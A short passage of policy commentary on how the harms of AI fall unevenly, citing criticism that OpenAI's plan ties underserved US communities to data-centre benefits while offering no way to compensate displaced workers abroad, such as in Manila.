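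The harm also falls unevenly within the United States. Tech Policy Press criticises OpenAI's plan because it links underserved communities to the promised benefits of AI infrastructure even though they bear the most direct harms of data centres. Extra payments to these communities could make the exchange fairer, but a fund that belongs to Americans has no comparable way to compensate a call-centre worker in Manila.
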